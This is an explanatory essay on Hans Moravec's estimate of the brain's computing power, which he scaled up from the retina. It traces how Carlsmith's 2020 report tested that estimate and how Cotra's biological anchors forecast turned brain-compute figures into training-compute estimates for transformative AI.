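# Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in the Carlsmith and Cotra reports

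## How Moravec turned the retina into a figure for the whole brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who worked for decades on programs that let robots see, wanted to know how fast a computer would have to be to do everything a human brain does. Nobody can measure this directly, so he started with the retina, a small piece of nervous tissue at the back of the eye whose job computer programs could already roughly do. He worked out how much computing that job takes, then scaled the figure up to the size of the brain. His book *Mind Children* gave a first answer in 1988. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, raised it tenfold to 100 trillion instructions per second.

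Two 2020 reports from Open Philanthropy returned to this kind of reasoning. The grant-making organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) surveyed ways of estimating the brain's computing power and tested the retina estimate among them. His colleague Ajeya Cotra drew on that work to forecast when it would become feasible to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution.

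### Units, and running against training

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that the computer stores in something like scientific notation. FLOP measure the amount of work, and FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measure speed. A machine that runs at 1e12 (a 1 followed by twelve zeros) FLOP/s for a hundred seconds does 1e14 FLOP of work. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1e14 is two orders of magnitude more than 1e12.

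Moravec used an older measure of speed, MIPS, or million instructions per second. An instruction is one basic step of a program and need not be floating-point arithmetic, so MIPS do not convert exactly to FLOP/s. In an exchange the journal published, *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998), Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote a study of brain emulation, objected that a MIPS rating depends heavily on the benchmark and the design of the chip. Moravec answered that his benchmarks usually agreed to within a factor of two. That is close enough for an estimate meant to be accurate to within a factor of ten.

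The other distinction is between running a system and training it. Running means using the finished system, while training means producing it by machine learning, which adjusts its internal settings over many examples. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, a program that sorts images into categories. It needs about 1e10 FLOP to classify one image, but training it took about 1e19 FLOP, a billion times more. Moravec's figure is the speed needed to run a machine that does what a brain does. He left the learning to bigger computers "at the factory".

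### The 1998 calculation

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue onto which the lens of the eye projects an image. Moravec counted about 100 million neurons in it, of five kinds. Light-sensitive cells feed horizontal and bipolar cells, followed by amacrine cells and then about a million ganglion cells, whose outgoing fibres form the optic nerve. Moravec took each fibre to signal a difference in brightness within one small patch of the image, either across space (an edge) or over time (motion). The retina therefore makes a million edge or motion detections per image, and it handles about ten images a second.

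Robot vision supplied the price. Programs that found edges or motion in comparable video needed about 100 instructions for each detection. Hence:

1,000,000 fibres × 100 instructions × 10 detections per second = 1e9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is in Moravec's account about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 1e14 instructions per second

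Every input is a round number, and an error in any of them changes the result by the same factor. Carlsmith traces the ten images a second to the rate at which people stop being able to tell separate frames apart, but notes that *Mind Children* also mentions flicker, which the eye can detect up to about 50 flashes a second. Using 50 would multiply the answer by five. The brain-to-retina ratio of 100,000 is also rounded. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, and a piece of tissue exactly one centimetre square and half a millimetre thick would fit into the brain 30,000 times. A smaller retina raises the ratio, but the dimensions he printed don't determine by how much. In a later version he used weight instead of volume, got a ratio of about 75,000, and rounded that up.

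### Why he started from a function

The obvious alternative is to count neurons, connections and signals per second. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls starting this way in the early 1970s, when he estimated the number of switching operations in the brain, compared them with switching in computer circuits, and got roughly 1e12 operations per second. In the 1998 exchange, Sandberg assumed 100 million cortical columns (groups of about a hundred neurons) with 1e14 links between them, 100 spikes per second along each link, and one instruction per spike. That comes to 1e16 instructions per second, ten thousand times Moravec's early count.

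The two counts differ so much because the anatomy does not determine what to count or how many computer steps each item is worth, so someone has to decide both. Moravec replied to Sandberg that we can learn little about a result from the number of switching events that produce it. "It is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it," he wrote. A brain built from slow components may need an enormous number of them to do something that a fast processor does in a few steps. Moravec started from a job that both the retina and a program can do, so he did not have to work out how much of the retina's activity was necessary for the result.

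This shortcut leaves few instructions for each neuron. Divided among the brain's 100 billion neurons, 1e14 instructions per second comes to 1,000 per second each. A real neuron can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second, so this allows about one instruction per pulse, which Moravec conceded is probably too little to simulate a neuron. He was instead counting on very efficient programs that imitate what a group of about a thousand neurons does as a whole. Each group gets a million instructions per second, or 1 MIPS, which the programmer can use in any way. The estimate therefore assumes that good shortcuts exist all over the brain, as they did for edge detection, and that somebody will find them.

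Moravec offered two checks on the result, but neither gives it much support. One used chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of the figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency independently, and if the winning machine had been ten times slower, one three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

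Moravec's other check used memory. Computers tend to have about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed. Moravec made the convenient guess that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores one byte. That gives the brain 100 million megabytes, which matches his estimate of 100 million MIPS.

### What changed between 1988 and 1998

The cost of the retina stayed the same. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, restated the book's figures in terms of the Cray 2, a leading supercomputer of the time: one Cray for the retina, at a billion computations per second, and ten thousand Crays for the brain, at ten trillion. Ten trillion operations per second is 1e13, or 10 teraops. (Carlsmith credits the 1988 book with 1e14, which is really the later figure.)

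The scaling factor rose from 10,000 to 100,000. Moravec says he scaled from retina to brain by neuron count in *Mind Children* and later switched to volume because "brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones". But on the counts in the 1998 paper, the brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would give 1e12 for the whole brain, not the book's 1e13. Perhaps he used a higher count in 1988; Sandberg put the brain at between 1e11 and 1e12 neurons, and the upper end gives a factor of exactly 10,000. Or he may already have made some allowance for size, since he notes in the book that the retina's neurons are smaller and more tightly packed than average.

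Moravec argued for scaling by volume on evolutionary grounds. Two small neurons use as much energy and material as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should have favoured whichever arrangement computes more per cubic millimetre, regardless of the number of cells. Scaling by volume implies that the average brain neuron does a hundred times as much computation as a retinal one. The retina's 1e9 instructions per second, spread over 100 million neurons, come to ten per second for each neuron, compared with 1,000 in the brain. Sandberg rejected this scaling because the two tissues are built differently, and Moravec acknowledged that the result could be too high or too low.

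### The dates, and the premise behind them

| | *Mind Children* (1988) | The 1998 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Retina | 1e9 per second | 1e9 per second |
| Scaling factor | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Whole brain | 1e13 per second | 1e14 per second |
| Large machine | $10 million supercomputer before 2010 | supercomputers "a decade hence" |
| Cheap machine | $1,000 personal computer by 2030 | cheap machines in the 2020s |

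The target rose tenfold, but the date for a cheap machine hardly moved because computers had been improving faster than the book assumed. By Moravec's account, computing power doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. *Power and Presence* (Moravec 1998), a summary of a chapter from his next book, puts a 1997 personal computer at a little over 100 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS would take a millionfold increase, or about twenty doublings. That would take until 2017 at one doubling a year, 2027 at one every 18 months, and 2037 at one every two years. The forecast of the 2020s would therefore have held if doubling had slowed to every 18 months, but not if it had returned to the post-war pace.

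Moravec cared more about the cheap machine than the supercomputer because he thought nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar computer to imitate one human when millions of humans were available for much less. In his view, machines with human-like abilities would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000.

All these dates are for hardware, though readers have since argued over whether Moravec also meant 2010 as a date for human-level AI. To get from a date for fast enough computers to a date for intelligent ones, he needed a further premise, which *Power and Presence* opens with: "The arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power."

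Moravec's evidence was the history of AI. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the machines that AI researchers used stayed at about 1 MIPS, because their budgets shrank as fast as prices fell. They had $10 million machines in the mid-1960s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Moravec says AI made little progress over those decades. After 1990 the power available to a single AI program doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive vehicles across the country. Computer companies had always supplied chess programs with their best machines, and those programs had improved steadily.

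Many people in AI disagreed, including Moravec's own adviser, John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy wrote that current ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He also thought existing computers could reach that level if they were programmed well enough. On that view, AI is limited by a lack of ideas, and a chart of computer prices is of very little use for predicting when they will come.

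The economist Robin Hanson objected to Moravec's choice of evidence. He argued that many AI researchers had avoided the fields where progress had followed hardware, such as chess, vision and speech, because those fields seemed to lack computing power. These researchers had chosen problems where they thought the shortage was knowledge, and Hanson saw no reason to expect progress on those problems to follow hardware. This seems to me the right objection, because Moravec cannot answer it with his examples.

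Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. He granted that knowledge is needed but did not show that faster computers would supply it.

Pressed further, Moravec said that "under current circumstances" computer power was "the pacing factor for AI", and that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vastly more of it. In a small model he used to illustrate this, a thousand researchers start with 100 MIPS each, the cost of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, which they reach in year 20. Dismissing half of them and spending the savings on hardware brings the date forward to year 19. Keeping only ten, each with a supercomputer, brings it forward to year 14, provided those ten can make all the discoveries the thousand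 would have made. Moravec doubted that they could, since he expected the software to come from a great deal of trial and error. He thought that much trial and error was feasible because evolution had produced natural intelligence in at most about 1e18 "survival experiments", and engineers had already repeated much of that work. Hanson pointed out that the model still didn't specify how many trials the job would take, what each would cost, or how the number of trials depends on the number of researchers.

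## How Carlsmith tested the retina estimate and what weight he gave it

Moravec asked how much computing would match the brain. Carlsmith asked the slightly different question of how many FLOP/s would be enough to do every cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith 2020) explains the difference with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge over a river and know of only one existing bridge. By studying it, you might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but you wouldn't know the smallest number that could span the river. And if the existing bridge is made of steel, no single number of bricks is "equivalent" to it. Similarly, the brain can be evidence that some amount of computing is enough, but the brain itself has no FLOP/s rating.

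Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods. The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model neurons and synapses in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose function machines can already roughly perform and scales up the computation they use to the whole brain, as Moravec did with the retina. The limit method sets an upper bound on the computing required, using the brain's power consumption of about 20 watts and Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. The communication method, which Carlsmith only sketched, infers the brain's computing power by comparing how fast brains and computers move information.

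### The jobs Moravec did not count

Moravec allows each ganglion cell 1,000 calculations per second, enough for only ten edge or motion detections. Carlsmith points out that retinas do much more. Some ganglion cells fire near the leading edge of a moving object, although the delay in the photoreceptors should make them lag behind it. When a regular series of flashes stops, the retina can signal that the expected flash is missing. It also adapts to light levels that vary by about nine orders of magnitude over a day, and it can suppress vision while the eye jumps between points.

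These extra jobs may not take much computation. Meister (2025), in *The Standard Model of the Retina*, argues that one simple kind of circuit explains many of them. In this model, each bipolar cell takes a weighted sum of the light falling on a small patch over a short time. Its synapse passes on mainly the positive part of the result, and a ganglion cell adds up the input from many bipolar cells, sometimes with inhibition from amacrine cells. One set of weights produces motion anticipation, while another makes a cell respond to movement in one direction only. A single number is usually enough to describe what each neuron is doing, so there is no need to simulate its branches.

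Meister had told Carlsmith much the same several years earlier. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019), he said that three variables capture adaptation to light about 80% correctly, and that adaptation would probably add little to the computation needed to run a model retina. Moravec's figure therefore omits some of the retina's functions, but that alone doesn't justify multiplying it by ten thousand.

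### Two networks that predict the retina's output

Carlsmith used two neural networks fitted to recordings from real retinas, and they did suggest a multiplication of that size. For one of them, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer convolutional network to predict how strongly each ganglion cell in a salamander retina would fire in response to natural images. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image. The network's predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses. The retina's own responses to repeated showings of the same image correlate at about 0.8, so the network was fairly close to the highest correlation it could be expected to reach.

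The neurobiologist Stephen Baccus, one of the network's creators, supplied the cost. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020) gives the calculation layer by layer. The input is a film of 50 × 50 pixels and 40 frames, each lasting 10 milliseconds. A filter in the first layer covers 15 × 15 pixels in all 40 frames, with one multiplication and one addition for each value and one more operation for a threshold. The network applies eight such filters at 36 × 36 positions:

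- Layer 1: (40 × 15 × 15 × 2 + 1) × 36 × 36 × 8 = 1.87e8 FLOP
- Layer 2: (8 × 11 × 11 × 2 + 1) × 26 × 26 × 8 = 1.05e7 FLOP
- Layer 3: 8 × 26 × 26 × 2 = 10,816 FLOP for each ganglion cell

For one cell that makes 1.97e8 FLOP every 10 milliseconds, or about 2e10 FLOP/s.

Nearly all of this computation happens in the first layer, and the amount is the same however many ganglion cells the network predicts. The computation per cell therefore depends on how many cells share that layer. With ten cells, about the number in a typical experiment, it is 2e9 FLOP/s per cell. Baccus could easily imagine 676 cells, which would reduce the figure to 3e7, or 2,500, which would reduce it to about 1e7. Carlsmith used 1e7, though he admitted that he had no clear idea how to choose the number of cells. If he had used ten, his estimate for the whole retina would have been 2e15 FLOP/s instead of 1e13.

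More sharing would not bring the network down to Moravec's level, because each additional cell needs its own 10,816 operations a hundred times a second, or about 1e6 FLOP/s. That alone is a thousand times Moravec's estimate per cell. The choice of 2,500 cells also gives the network only one pixel per ganglion cell. Baccus said the human retina has five million cones, the photoreceptors that work in bright light, and a million ganglion cells, and noted that a larger input would require more computation.

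The other network is from *Multilayer Recurrent Network Models of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses* (Batty, Merel and colleagues, 2017). It is recurrent, meaning it carries information forward from one moment to the next, and it predicts the responses of cells in primate retinas, which are a better guide to human retinas than salamander retinas are. Carlsmith estimated that the network needs about 1e5 FLOP for each 0.83-millisecond step, or 1e8 FLOP/s. He wasn't sure how the computation would grow with the number of cells, so he counted all of it toward a single cell.

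Assigning all of the recurrent network's computation to a single cell probably overstates the computation per cell, because Batty and colleagues designed their networks to share features among cells. It also makes the comparison between the two networks rather arbitrary. The convolutional network appears to need a tenth as much computation per cell as the recurrent one, but it would have appeared to need 200 times as much if Carlsmith had assigned its computation to a single cell as well.

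For a million ganglion cells, the two figures come to 1e13 and 1e14 FLOP/s, which are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's 1e9. But Moravec's programs only had to find the edges a robot needs, while the networks have to reproduce the spikes that a particular cell fired, moment by moment. Some of that detail may not affect what an animal sees. If so, the networks do computation that a machine with good vision could skip.

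Matching spikes can also be too lax a test. Baccus observed that a model might miss a tiger hiding in the bushes and lose only a tiny fraction of its correlation score. The networks also had easy conditions, with small black-and-white images, a narrow range of scenes and no large changes in lighting. Baccus's laboratory had not checked whether its model reproduced how different cells fire together, which most people in the field think is important.

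### Retinal models since 2020

Later models predict the same cells somewhat better, but they don't show how much computing the task needs. In *Higher-Order Convolution Improves Neural Predictivity in the Retina* (2025), Azeglio, Calbiague Garcia and colleagues changed the first layer of the Maheswaranathan network so that it could multiply neighbouring pixels together as well as add them up. On the salamander data, this raised the correlation from 0.72 to 0.75, against a ceiling of 0.80. The extra terms go into the layer that already used by far the most computing, so a version of the same size would need more.

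In *Modeling Retinal Ganglion Cells with Neural Differential Equations*, Dobek, Jankowski and Krawiec (2025) rebuilt the convolutional network and compared it with smaller models that had a fifth to an eighth as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The smaller models were better at predicting how strongly cells fired but worse at predicting when, and their correlations were lower (0.48 against 0.57 on one set of nine cells). Having fewer parameters also doesn't necessarily mean using proportionally fewer FLOP. The first layer in Baccus's calculation has about 72,000 weights, but the network uses each of them at 1,296 positions, a hundred times a second.

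A network can also predict the retina's output correctly while using a different mechanism. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (Virgili and Marre, 2025) describes a deep network that correctly predicted the response to a missing flash. Its makers examined the network and concluded that the response might come from several types of bipolar cell feeding the same ganglion cell. Later work found that the key component was an amacrine cell whose inhibitory synapses weaken with use. Many different networks can fit the same recordings, so the size of one that fits is weak evidence of how much computing the retina's job requires. Virgili and Marre do think that models need at least three layers to handle natural films, which is some evidence against going back to very simple models.

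Models of single neurons raise the same problem on a larger scale. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) needed a very large network to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. Carlsmith multiplied the network's FLOP/s by the brain's 1e11 neurons and got 1e21 FLOP/s. He gave this result little weight on its own, partly because the network had to predict the neuron's voltage and individual spikes very precisely, and a smaller network might be good enough.

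### From the retina to the brain

Even with the right figure for the retina, someone has to decide what to scale by. Carlsmith tried five measures, and applied each to Moravec's estimate and to the two networks:

| Basis for scaling | Scaling factor | From Moravec's 1e9 | From the convolutional network's 1e13 | From the recurrent network's 1e14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 | 4e16 to 1e18 | 4e17 to 1e19 |
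| Volume | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 | 4e16 to 1e18 | 4e17 to 1e19 |
| Neurons | 1e3 to 1e4 | 1e12 to 1e13 | 1e16 to 1e17 | 1e17 to 1e18 |
| Synapses | 1e5 to 1e6 | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1e18 to 1e19 | 1e19 to 1e20 |
| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 | 4e16 | 4e17 |

Moravec's figure thus gives 1e12 to 1e15 calculations per second for the brain, and the networks give 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s.

Some of the spread comes from disagreement about physical facts such as the retina's weight. Moravec's ratio by weight, which he rounded up to 100,000, assumed a retina of 0.02 grams and a brain of 1,500 grams. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, whom Carlsmith also cites, estimated the retina at 0.4 grams. That lowers the ratio to 3,750, and 1e9 × 3,750 is about 4e12. The brain's total falls by a factor of about 25 because a heavier retina means less computing per gram, even though the estimate of the retina's own computing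 is unchanged. The energy figure is not an independent check on this, because Sarpeshkar calculated the retina's energy use from the same 0.4 grams.

In the 1998 exchange that also included Hanson, Sandberg used neuron counts to estimate that the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times the retina's computing power. He concluded that Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. This must be a slip, since multiplying the retina's 1e9 by those ratios gives 1e12 to 1e13, which makes Moravec's 1e14 10 to 100 times too large. Moravec replied that a neuron with ten thousand synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each, so counting neurons misses most of what matters.

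Sandberg's deeper worry was that the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. Evolution has highly optimised it for one job, and it has to be a flat sheet, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that could have much more computing power. Moravec agreed that the retina was untypical and said he would have used another structure if he had known of a convincing computer equivalent. He thought his estimate could be biased in either direction, and neither he nor Sandberg had a measurement that could settle the question. Because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin and transparent, evolution may have packed an unusual amount of computing into it, which would make his figure for the brain too high. Or the need for transparency may have ruled out better designs that the rest of the brain was free to use, which would make his figure too low.

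The retina specialists Carlsmith interviewed were surprisingly comfortable with scaling up from the retina to the whole brain. Meister did not think the retina was particularly simple, since it has perhaps a hundred types of cell and uses almost every known neurotransmitter. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, he was sympathetic to using it to set an upper limit on the computing power needed to simulate the brain. He expected human-level AI to need less, because the brain uses huge numbers of noisy neurons to represent things that silicon can represent reliably with far fewer parts.

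Baccus was more guarded. Asked whether modelling a cortical neuron would take about as much computing as modelling a retinal one, he answered "maybe", though he thought a comparison by volume might work. According to Open Philanthropy, he was concerned that a cortical neuron can have tens of thousands of inputs and that the cortex is full of feedback between regions, whereas signals in the retina flow mostly one way. Feedback might make the exact timing of spikes matter, and a model that averages over 10 milliseconds would blur that timing. Even then, Baccus expected that programmers could keep track of timing without simulating the biology in detail.

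The third specialist, E.J. Chichilnisky, works on artificial retinas at Stanford. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky, January 23, 2020* (2020), he called the retina a very reasonable starting assumption for what we will need to understand about the brain, but doubted that anyone understood it well enough yet. According to the notes, "The data on the retina aren't in, and they won't be in for a ..." His laboratory had recorded from about 500,000 ganglion cells, and its members thought even that might not be enough.

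Baccus, by contrast, thought that researchers were close to full models of the retina's responses to natural scenes. Researchers still disagree in much the same way. In 2025 Meister wrote that the study of the retina had reached "a remarkable state of completion", while Virgili and Marre wrote that the understanding of its responses to natural scenes was still limited.

### Why spikes and synapses counted for more

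Carlsmith put most weight on the mechanistic method. The brain has roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and he assumed the average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 1e13 to 1e15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP per spike gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. He thought this could plausibly cover learning too, although that was one of the less certain parts of the estimate.

This range is imprecise, covering four orders of magnitude, but the retina-based range covers eight. The retina's own computation could be anything from 1e9 to 1e14, and the scaling factor anything from 1e3 to 1e6. The mechanistic method also estimates the whole brain directly, so it does not need the cortex to resemble the retina.

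Counting small events can badly overstate the useful computing they produce, as Moravec complained. Carlsmith tried this kind of count on a V100, a computer chip that AI developers were using at the time. It has 2e10 transistors and ticks about 1e9 times a second. One FLOP per transistor per tick would make 2e19 FLOP/s, but the chip can do only about 1e14. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked would overestimate its computing power by a factor of 200,000. This was one of Carlsmith's reasons for finding the arguments for smaller budgets stronger than those for larger ones.

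The retinal networks, by contrast, suggested a figure above 1e17. Carlsmith treated them as only weak evidence. The computer scientist Barak Pearlmutter had told him that he expected Moravec's estimates of the computing needed for robot vision to be accurate. If both those estimates and the networks' figure were right, detecting edges and motion would account for at most a ten-thousandth of the retina's computing, and the functions Moravec left out would account for the rest. Carlsmith found that surprising and thought it more likely that the networks used far more computing than the task requires.

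Carlsmith also made a comparison with EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. It needs about 1e10 FLOP/s to process ten images a second. That is half of what the convolutional network uses to predict the responses of 2,500 ganglion cells, although EfficientNet-B2 takes in about 60 times as many values per image and must do something like edge detection to recognise objects. Both comparisons are good reasons to think the network figures are too high. They don't show that 1e9 FLOP/s is enough for the retina, since nobody has built a program that does everything on Carlsmith's list using so little computation.

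Carlsmith also used EfficientNet for his other functional estimate, which was based on the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. In the middle version, he assumed that fully human-level image recognition would take 100 times as much computing as EfficientNet, or 1e12 FLOP/s. He also assumed that this task uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, which is 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's. That gives 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith said he was making up some of these numbers, and compared the exercise to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" He took the result as weak evidence that the mechanistic range was not much too low.

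| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic, the range Carlsmith took most seriously | 1e13 to 1e17 |
| Functional, from Moravec's retina figure | 1e12 to 1e15 |
| Functional, from the retinal networks | 1e16 to 1e20 |
| Functional, from the visual cortex | 1e13 to 3e17 |
| Limit | 1e19 to 7e21 |
| Communication | 1e14 or less, or 1e16 to 3e17, depending on the comparison |

Carlsmith concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to do what the brain does, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 is needed. These are personal judgements, and he warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. Cotra later used the 1e15 figure, which is ten times Moravec's 1998 estimate. Carlsmith reached it mainly by counting spikes at synapses, a method close to the one Moravec had given up in favour of basing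 his estimate on the retina.

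## How Cotra went from the brain's computing power to a date for transformative AI

Moravec's dates mark when a computer fast enough to run a human-level mind becomes affordable. He expected robots to be trained on factory computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as their own, but his forecast left out the cost of that training. Cotra (2020) focused on this cost in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She asked when someone could afford the training compute (the total FLOP used in training) for transformative AI (TAI).

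The two amounts of computation can differ greatly. A factory computer 1,000 times as fast as Moravec's figure for the brain would run at 1e17 operations per second and could put a robot through 32 years of experience in 12 days. The same machine would need three million years for a training run of 1e31 FLOP, one of the smaller requirements Cotra considered.

Cotra doesn't mention Moravec in the part of her report that calculates training compute. She cites "Joe's report" (Carlsmith's) for the number of synapses and how often they fire. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a review of her work, also traces her figure for the whole brain to Carlsmith, so that figure rests mainly on his spike count rather than on the retina. Carlsmith noted that brain estimates play a different role in her project than in forecasts like Moravec's.

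Cotra looked at one route to transformative AI, meaning AI that would raise economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. The route was to train a single model so capable that running many copies of it would have this effect. According to Astral Codex Ten, she saw reasons to think the date for this route was too late and others to think it was too early, and used it as a central estimate.

### From the brain to an AI system

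Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 1e15 FLOP/s, but she assumed that a transformative model would need 1e16. The computing a program needs depends on how well it is designed. Using the brain's fixed figure directly would give the same estimate in 1980 as in 2020, even though AI researchers had learned to design better programs in between.

The factor of ten is a judgement. One piece of evidence was a comparison by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the report, which found that human inventions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts. However, a transformative model could skip many things that brains evolved to do. Cotra also checked the result against animals. On her numbers, the AI models of 2020 should have been less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which she thought was consistent with what people saw.

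Cotra measured a model's running compute in FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a human does in one second, which for reading is three or four words. Running the same model a thousand times faster takes a thousand times more FLOP/s but doesn't change its FLOP per subjective second.

Cotra next estimated how many parameters the model would have. In most neural networks, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP each time the network processes an input. Cotra expected a transformative model to process an input 0.1 to 10 times per subjective second, since people speak about 2.5 words a second and react in 100 to 250 milliseconds. A model running at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would then have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. She divided 1e16 by about 30 to get a central estimate of 3e14 parameters, slightly below the number of synapses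 in the brain.

### Six guesses at the training compute

Cotra used six biological anchors, quantities from biology used to estimate how much computing it takes to produce an intelligent system. The simplest, the lifetime anchor, starts from the 1e24 FLOP that a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s does in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, "somewhat arbitrarily", because AI systems learn much less efficiently than children. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also be born with useful knowledge from evolution.

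The evolution anchor counts all the computation in animals' nervous systems since neurons first appeared, about 1e16 seconds ago. Cotra assumed an average population of 1e21 animals, each with about the computing power of a nematode worm, 1e4 FLOP/s:

1e16 seconds × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s = 1e41 FLOP

The other four anchors use the brain to set the size of the model, then estimate how much training a model of that size would need:

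training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, P is its number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of examples it must learn from. Cotra's middle value for α was 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples. H, which she called the effective horizon length, is the length of each example in subjective seconds. She defined it as the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.

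For a model that predicts the next word, H can be about one second, because each word shows immediately whether the prediction was right. Cotra worried that a transformative model would need much longer examples. It would have to learn new jobs or areas of science about as quickly as a person does, and standard training methods are far less efficient than that. Training would therefore have to find a model that is itself good at learning. Evolution selected for this ability over generations lasting months or years, and it might take that long to see which of two models learns better.

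Researchers might also find ways to shorten the examples. People can reward an action that looks sensible without waiting years for its results, and a model could learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 played at a high level with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasted about twenty. Cotra considered horizons from one second to several years plausible, and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She split the range into three neural-network anchors, with horizons centred on about 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year.

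The genome anchor uses the same formula but sets the parameter count to the number of bytes in the human genome, 7.5e8. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes that build brains, rather than through all possible brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything similar, since each parameter would have to control millions of operations. She found the anchor more plausible as a guess at how many long examples an ordinary network would need.

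| Anchor | Calculation | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds × 1,000 | 1e27, later raised to 1e28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Formula with H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | Formula with P = 7.5e8 and H from 1 to 32 years | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Formula with H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
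| Long-horizon network | Formula with H from 12 days to 32 years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 1e16 seconds × 1e25 FLOP/s | 1e41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | None | None | 10% |

(Cotra's text starts the long-horizon range at 8.8 hours, but that must be a slip, since it doesn't fit the median of one year or her statement that all three ranges are equally wide.)

Putting middle values into the formula does not reproduce the medians in the table. With 1,700 for K, which Cotra used in an example about video games, and her central figures for everything else, the results are 2 to 20 times higher. This may be because she combined a whole range of values for each factor.

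### How she weighted them

Each weight is Cotra's probability that the least training compute that would be enough with 2020 methods is about what that anchor predicts. She gave a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's amount or less would be enough. AI had already matched some evolved abilities with a tiny fraction of that compute. Training AlphaStar took about 1e23 FLOP in total, less than the world's animals performed in one second, so if the evolution anchor were accurate, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than a primitive jellyfish.

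The other 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low, for example because existing training methods could never find a transformative model however long they ran. In that case, Cotra's forecast assumes no transformative AI before 2100. She thought someone could defend a probability of 25% for this possibility, but she did not see how anyone could defend 50%.

Cotra gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor's amount of computation or less would be enough, and divided this among the five anchors that required the least computation according to how plausible she found them. She gave the medium horizon the most because she expected researchers to find ways to shorten the training examples, but not to minutes. She found the genome anchor less plausible because nobody had built a model that could learn a new video game as fast as a person, although researchers had tried to make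 models that learn quickly. She estimated that such a model would cost about $200 million to train if it were an ordinary network, but only a few million if the genome anchor were right.

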